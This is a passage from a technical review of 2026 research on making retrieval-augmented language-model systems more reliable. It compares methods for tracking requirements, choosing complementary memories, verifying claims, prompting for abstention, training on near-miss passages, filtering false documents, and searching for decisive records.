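An ordinary program ensures that no open requirement disappears without an explicit reason and no recorded evidence is deleted, but the language model still decides whether a passage resolves a requirement.

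One test question was who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper. ExecutionRAG recorded Frederick Douglass as the publisher and correctly answered Helen Pitts Douglass. A-RAG, the same system without the list, found William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper, and used its remaining searches to look into Nell's marriage.

Wei and colleagues ran both systems on 1,000 MuSiQue questions, using GPT-4o mini, and sorted the wrong answers by cause:

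| Cause | A-RAG | ExecutionRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | 382 | 234 |
| Reasoning error, including premature answers | 52 | 138 |
| Abstention | 36 | 70 |
| Disagreement between two scoring methods | 81 | 91 |
| Total | 551 | 533 |

Failures from missing evidence fell by 148, but total failures fell by only 18 because premature answers, other reasoning errors and abstentions rose. Wei and colleagues conclude that the main problem shifts from finding evidence to checking whether it is sufficient.

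The categories exaggerate that shift. When ExecutionRAG marks a requirement as resolved too early, the mistake counts as a reasoning error even if a passage is missing. A-RAG keeps no list of requirements, so the same mistake counts as missing evidence. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this makes reasoning errors more visible in ExecutionRAG, but it also makes the fall in missing evidence look larger. In principle, a passage could have been missing in all 138 reasoning errors. Counting them as missing evidence would bring that total to 372, just below A-RAG's 382.

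Either way, the main concern is that the model answers too early. If it reads the letter, assumes a price rise and marks the reason as resolved, its answer is only half right, but the record makes it look complete.

In the main results, accuracy on MuSiQue rose from 44.9% to 50.2%, although the failure counts imply a gain of only 1.8 points. With a different search model, the gain was 0.5 points. The list helped much more on 2WikiMultiHopQA (59.8% to 74.3%) and very little on HotpotQA (78.6% to 79.8%). The cost per MuSiQue question nearly doubled, from $0.0034 to $0.0064. A version that wrote the list once and never updated it still scored 48.3% on MuSiQue, so writing down the requirements may account for much of the benefit, even without updates. GPT-4o mini is an old, small model, and a stronger one might keep track of two requirements without help.

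### Choosing passages that add something new

An approach that takes less computation is to change which passages the system keeps from a single search. In *Recall What Is Missing*, Feng and Fan (2026) propose MemPursuit, a method for AI agents that store memories of past conversations. Like many search programs, it represents the question and each memory as a vector, a list of numbers that partly represents the text's meaning. It first picks the memory most similar to the question. It then works out which part of the question's vector that memory doesn't cover, and picks the memory that best matches that part.

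If *q* is the question's vector and the selected memories *m* have weights *α*, the remainder is

*r* = *q* − Σ *α*ₘ*m*

The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. After each choice, MemPursuit recalculates them to bring the weighted sum as close to *q* as possible.

In this invented example, each vector has only two numbers. The first stands for the end of a contract and the second for a reason. The question's vector is (0.8, 0.6).

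| Document | Vector | Similarity to the question | Match with the remainder after the first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halden letter | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.94 | Already chosen |
| Another letter about a contract | (1, 0) | 0.80 | −0.16 |
| Memo | (0, 1) | 0.60 | 0.32 |

An ordinary ranking would put the memo last. MemPursuit picks the Halden letter first, which leaves a remainder of (−0.16, 0.32), and then picks the memo.

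In one case, the question was which of Deborah's family and friends had died. The usual ranking returned several memories about her father, while MemPursuit found her father, her mother and a friend named Karlie.

When the system could keep ten memories per question, MemPursuit raised accuracy on the LoCoMo collection by 7.2 points overall, and from 63.1% to 75.9% on questions that needed several linked facts. The selection included a memory from every marked conversation for 84.5% of questions, up from 77.1%. Feng and Fan also added the method to four existing memory systems, whose accuracy rose by 2.5 to 9.3 points with ten memories, although one got worse at questions about time. MemPursuit requires no training and no extra calls to a language model. A slower model that rescored every candidate was more accurate, but MemPursuit achieved about 73% of its gain in 3% of the time.

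The method depends entirely on the vectors, and Feng and Fan note that it can't reason about how a memory relates to the question. It could therefore miss the real memo, which is mostly about refrigeration certificates. The question never mentions these, so the memo's vector may not match the remainder at all. ExecutionRAG has an advantage here because its second query can use the date it found in the letter.

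### Checking each part of the answer

Even with better search, a model can accept an unsupported reason. To catch this, a system can split the answer into claims and check each one against the documents. In *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), a model splits the answer without seeing the documents, so they can't influence how it words the claims. A checker then looks for passages that support or contradict each claim, and checks the claim again with the full context. The system flags the whole answer if any claim fails.

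If a claim is just "prices had gone up", a letter about Orrin's prices could seem to support it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) includes a checklist for whether each claim names its subject and gives enough detail, such as a date, for a reader to find the right evidence from the claim alone. A suitable claim for option B would be "The wholesaler ended the Halden contract on 30 June because Halden had raised its prices". This version also keeps the causal link, which matters because Liu and Zhao's models caught few or no unsupported connections when they checked the facts separately without the links.

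*Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) treats a claim that fails a check as refuted if the passages contradict it and as ungrounded if they merely fail to support it. If the system has only the letter, the lapsed certificate and the price rise are both ungrounded, and it should search again. Once it also has the memo, the price rise is refuted and the system should drop it.

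Even an imperfect check can help a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a check rejects 80% of false parts but also 5% of true ones, and that its mistakes on different parts are independent.

| Answer | Chance that both parts pass |
|---|---|
| Right name, right reason | 0.95 × 0.95 = 90% |
| Right name, invented reason | 0.95 × 0.20 = 19% |

If 80 of 100 answers are correct and 20 are half-right, about 72 correct and 4 half-right answers pass. The error rate among the answers that users see falls from 20% to about 5%, but about 8 correct answers fail. Longer correct answers fail more often, and one with ten parts would pass only 60% of the time.

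Checks tested in studies can be much weaker than this. The best judge in Madiraju's study rejected 2.0% of intact solutions and 29.3% of those with an invented fact. At those rates, about 78 correct and 14 half-right answers would pass, so 15% of the passing answers would be half-right. But that judge didn't compare each claim with a source. GPT-4o did far better when Kwok and colleagues gave it the correct medical passage, so a check's accuracy probably depends heavily on the evidence and the task.

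Requiring a word-for-word quotation for every claim would make the check stricter. A program can confirm that the quotation appears in the document, so the only thing left to judge is whether it supports the claim.

However, a missing quotation doesn't prove that a claim lacks support. In the clinical answers tested in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. When a second model searched the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, the supported share rose to 85.1%. Unless the second model accepted too many claims as supported, a system that dropped every claim without adequate quotations would have removed many sound ones. In an extreme case, one check in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) counts any claim without a declared source passage as unsupported, so methods that never declare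 one are 100% unsupported by definition.

Checks that use less compute measure similarity, so they may accept half-right answers. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) scores a claim by multiplying a document's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim, then taking the highest product across documents. The Halden letter closely resembles both the question and the claim that the contract ended because of prices, so that claim could score well even though no document supports the reason it gives.

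### Prompts that ask for caution

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be careful, but the results are mixed. Plain instructions to look for errors or to stick to the source worked well in earlier studies by Li and colleagues and by Mohammadi. Madiraju used a more elaborate prompt that told a small model, Gemma-4-E2B, to label each question ANSWER, ASK or REJECT before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and its rate of correctly rejecting contradictory questions fell from 30% to 5%. Madiraju tested only one prompt on one model and doesn't claim that such prompts fail in general.

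In MISLEADQA, Wang and colleagues told six models to use only passages that apply to the question, not to correct them from memory, and to abstain if applicable passages were missing or in conflict. These are the averages:

| Passages supplied | Response | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope only | Correct | 56.8% | 7.0% |
| Out-of-scope only | Lure | 29.3% | 15.1% |
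| Out-of-scope only | Abstained | 12.2% | 77.9% |
| Gold only | Correct | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| Out-of-scope and gold | Correct | 98.8% | 93.8% |
| False and gold | Abstained | 1.7% | 44.5% |

Most of the drop from 56.8% to 7.0% comes from models following the instruction, which prohibits answers from memory, when an out-of-scope passage gives them nothing else to answer from. The drop with the gold passage alone is a drawback of the instruction, because that passage applies to the question and nothing conflicts with it. The instruction was also only partly effective. The models should have abstained every time a false passage contradicted the gold one, but they did so in fewer than half of cases.

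Setiawan compared five policies on three small models. Three of the policies were prompts, and the other two checked the passages against the model's memory. The false-abstention column covers questions the model had answered correctly under the "abstain if information is missing" prompt, so the score for that prompt is zero by construction.

| Policy | Answered when a passage was misleading | Answered when the evidence was good | False abstentions with good evidence |
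|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance on abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Abstain if information is missing | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0.0% |
| Reason about sufficiency first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Abstain if the answer conflicts with memory | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts memory | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

When Setiawan added the plain instruction to abstain, 378 answers to well-supported questions disappeared, but 54.2% of those answers had been wrong. Step-by-step reasoning about whether the passage was sufficient added little, which makes sense because a misleading passage does contain enough information for an answer.

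The two memory checks look safest but discard many correct answers. They would also be useless for the wholesaler's archive, because no model will have learned why a private company dropped a haulier. When the model has no confident memory, both checks fall back on the plain instruction. For example, one model declined 95% of HotpotQA questions when it had no passages, and checking against memory lowered its rate of answering misleading questions only from 13.6% to 13.0%.

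### Correct, wrong and abstained answers

A system that never answers is never wrong, so a low error rate alone proves little. An experiment by Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues (2025), in *PRISMRAG*, shows the trade-off well. They gave Llama 3.3 70B two similar prompts, one of which put more stress on saying "I don't know":

| Prompt | Correct | Wrong | No full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra stress | 69.2% | 18.7% | 12.1% |
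| With the extra stress | 63.2% | 15.5% | 21.4% |

Per hundred questions, the cautious prompt prevented 3.2 wrong answers but lost 6.0 correct ones. The prompt is worth using only if a wrong answer does at least 1.9 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

Evaluations should also report the three rates separately for questions with and without sufficient evidence. Abstaining is a mistake if the model has both the letter and the memo, but correct if it has only the letter. An overall abstention rate combines these cases, so it can rise either because the system recognizes insufficient evidence more reliably or because it abstains more often regardless of the evidence.

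### Training on near-miss passages

Training can target the errors more directly than a prompt. To build PrismRAG, Kachuee and colleagues had a model write a second version of a passage that answered a question, keeping the style but changing names, places or dates. The model also made the question more open-ended, so that both passages seemed to offer an answer. The researchers used another prompt to score how confusing each result was from 1 to 5, and kept those that scored at least 4.

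They trained Llama 3.1 70B on about 2,600 of these examples, each with the original passage and its altered copy, and on about 7,750 others that taught it to plan its reasoning before answering. They then tested it on 12 question sets, scoring it by the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. The average score rose from 78.4% to 83.8%. Training the same model to quote relevant text before answering raised the average to 80.1%, and training it directly on final answers lowered it to 73.1%.

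The changes on individual question sets differed widely from the average. The largest gain was on TechQA, from 58% to 82%, but wrong answers there rose slightly, from 3% to 4%. The score improved because the model refused less and gave more answers that the graders could confirm. On FinQA, a set of financial questions, the score fell from 83% to 71%, and on HotpotQA it fell from 93% to 89%. Each of these sets had only 100 questions, so a change of a few points means little.

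On CRAG, the largest set with 643 questions, correct answers rose from 59.1% to 62.1% and wrong ones fell from 24.9% to 22.9%. It is hard to say how much of this modest gain came from the altered passages. Kachuee and colleagues report results with each kind of training removed, but the rates in one of those rows add up to 97.9%, and two of the scores don't match the rates beside them.

Altered passages are a reasonable stand-in for a memo about the wrong year, but less so for option B, which no passage supports. The researchers also removed CRAG's questions with false premises, so the tests don't show whether the training helps a model resist an invented detail in a question.

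### Filtering out false passages

Another approach is to look for false passages before the main model reads anything. Won, An and Lee (2026), in *Sieve and Sage*, trained a small classifier, the Sieve, to recognise sets of documents in which a false document contradicts the correct one. If the Sieve finds such a contradiction, the system abstains at once. Otherwise, the documents go to a larger model, the Sage, which answers or abstains for lack of evidence. The Sage has about 54 times as many parameters as the Sieve, and the system ran up to twice as fast as DTA-chatQA, an earlier model trained to abstain.

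On 491 medical questions, the new system's overall accuracy was 68.2%, compared with 29.7% for DTA-chatQA. The published rates make it possible to work out where the difference arose:

| Evidence supplied | Response | DTA-chatQA | Sieve and Sage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient, no false document (116) | Correct | 54 | 46 |
| Sufficient, no false document (116) | Wrong | 52 | 54 |
| Sufficient, no false document (116) | Abstained | 10 | 16 |
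| Missing, or mixed with a false document (375) | Abstained | 108 | 289 |
| Missing, or mixed with a false document (375) | Answered | 267 | 86 |

The new system's whole advantage comes from the 375 questions with bad evidence. On the 116 with good evidence, it gave eight fewer correct answers and two more wrong ones. In an archive where most searches return good evidence, DTA-chatQA could do slightly better than the new system. The scoring also favours caution, since it counts any answer as an error when a false document is present, even if the model finds the correct document and answers correctly.

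A system that detects a problem in its documents doesn't always have to abstain. When the Sieve detected a problem, Won and colleagues had it remove each of the five documents in turn, test the remaining four, and pass a clean set to the Sage. On the questions the Sieve had flagged, this raised accuracy from 24.7% to 86.7% in one collection and from 38.0% to 94.3% in another.

Those results are impressive, but it isn't obvious why the method works so well. If one memo gives the certificate as the cause and another gives prices, removing either one ends the contradiction. The Sieve must be using some other clue to choose which to drop, possibly traces of how the researchers made the false documents, most of which were artificial. The researchers also needed up to 200 labelled examples to adapt the Sieve to each specialist field. They have not yet tested it on naturally occurring errors or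 on archives where several false documents agree with one another.

### Searching for evidence that settles a conflict

A filter can't recover a document the search didn't find. Suppose the search returns the letter and several copies of the memo that wrongly blames prices, but misses the correct memo in the archive. Searching again with the same question may only return more copies of the wrong memo.

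Zhao, Zou and Liu (2026), in *Socrates-RAG*, tested a system for this situation. It lists the competing answers, picks an unresolved fact that would decide between them, and searches for it. It can then use what it finds in a second search. A program checks that the cited pages include an official record, or a chain of such records, that connects the answer to the subject of the question. If they don't, the system abstains.

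The test used 48 invented worlds of archives, vaults and storage rules, so no model could answer from memory. Each began with a provisional notice and several planted pages that supported the same false answer. The comparison system used the same language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and also had two searches, but it wrote ordinary queries about the subject.

| Result | Ordinary queries | Socrates-RAG |
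|---|---|---|
| Correct, one search needed (24) | 24 | 24 |
| Correct, two linked searches needed (24) | 14 | 21 |
| Wrong answers (48) | 1 | 0 |

Overall accuracy rose from 79.2% to 93.8%, entirely because of the cases that needed two linked searches. In most of the cases that improved, the first search found an official record that named an archive or a rule, and the second search used that name to find the final record. The ordinary queries stayed general and kept returning planted pages. Two defences that only filter or combine the initial documents gave no correct answers, and couldn't have, because the decisive record wasn't among those documents.

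The difference comes from eight wins and one loss, so its size is uncertain. Socrates-RAG also wrote 84% more text and took 60% longer. Its advantage nearly disappeared in smaller trials where the initial documents named the record to look for, or where the model could guess what kind of source it needed. Zhao and colleagues used one language model and a simple word-matching search, and they did not design their planted pages to defeat this strategy.

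The invented worlds also had an official record that settled every dispute, which a company archive may lack. If two internal memos disagree about why the Halden contract ended and nothing else in the archive addresses the question, further searching won't help, and the system should report the disagreement.
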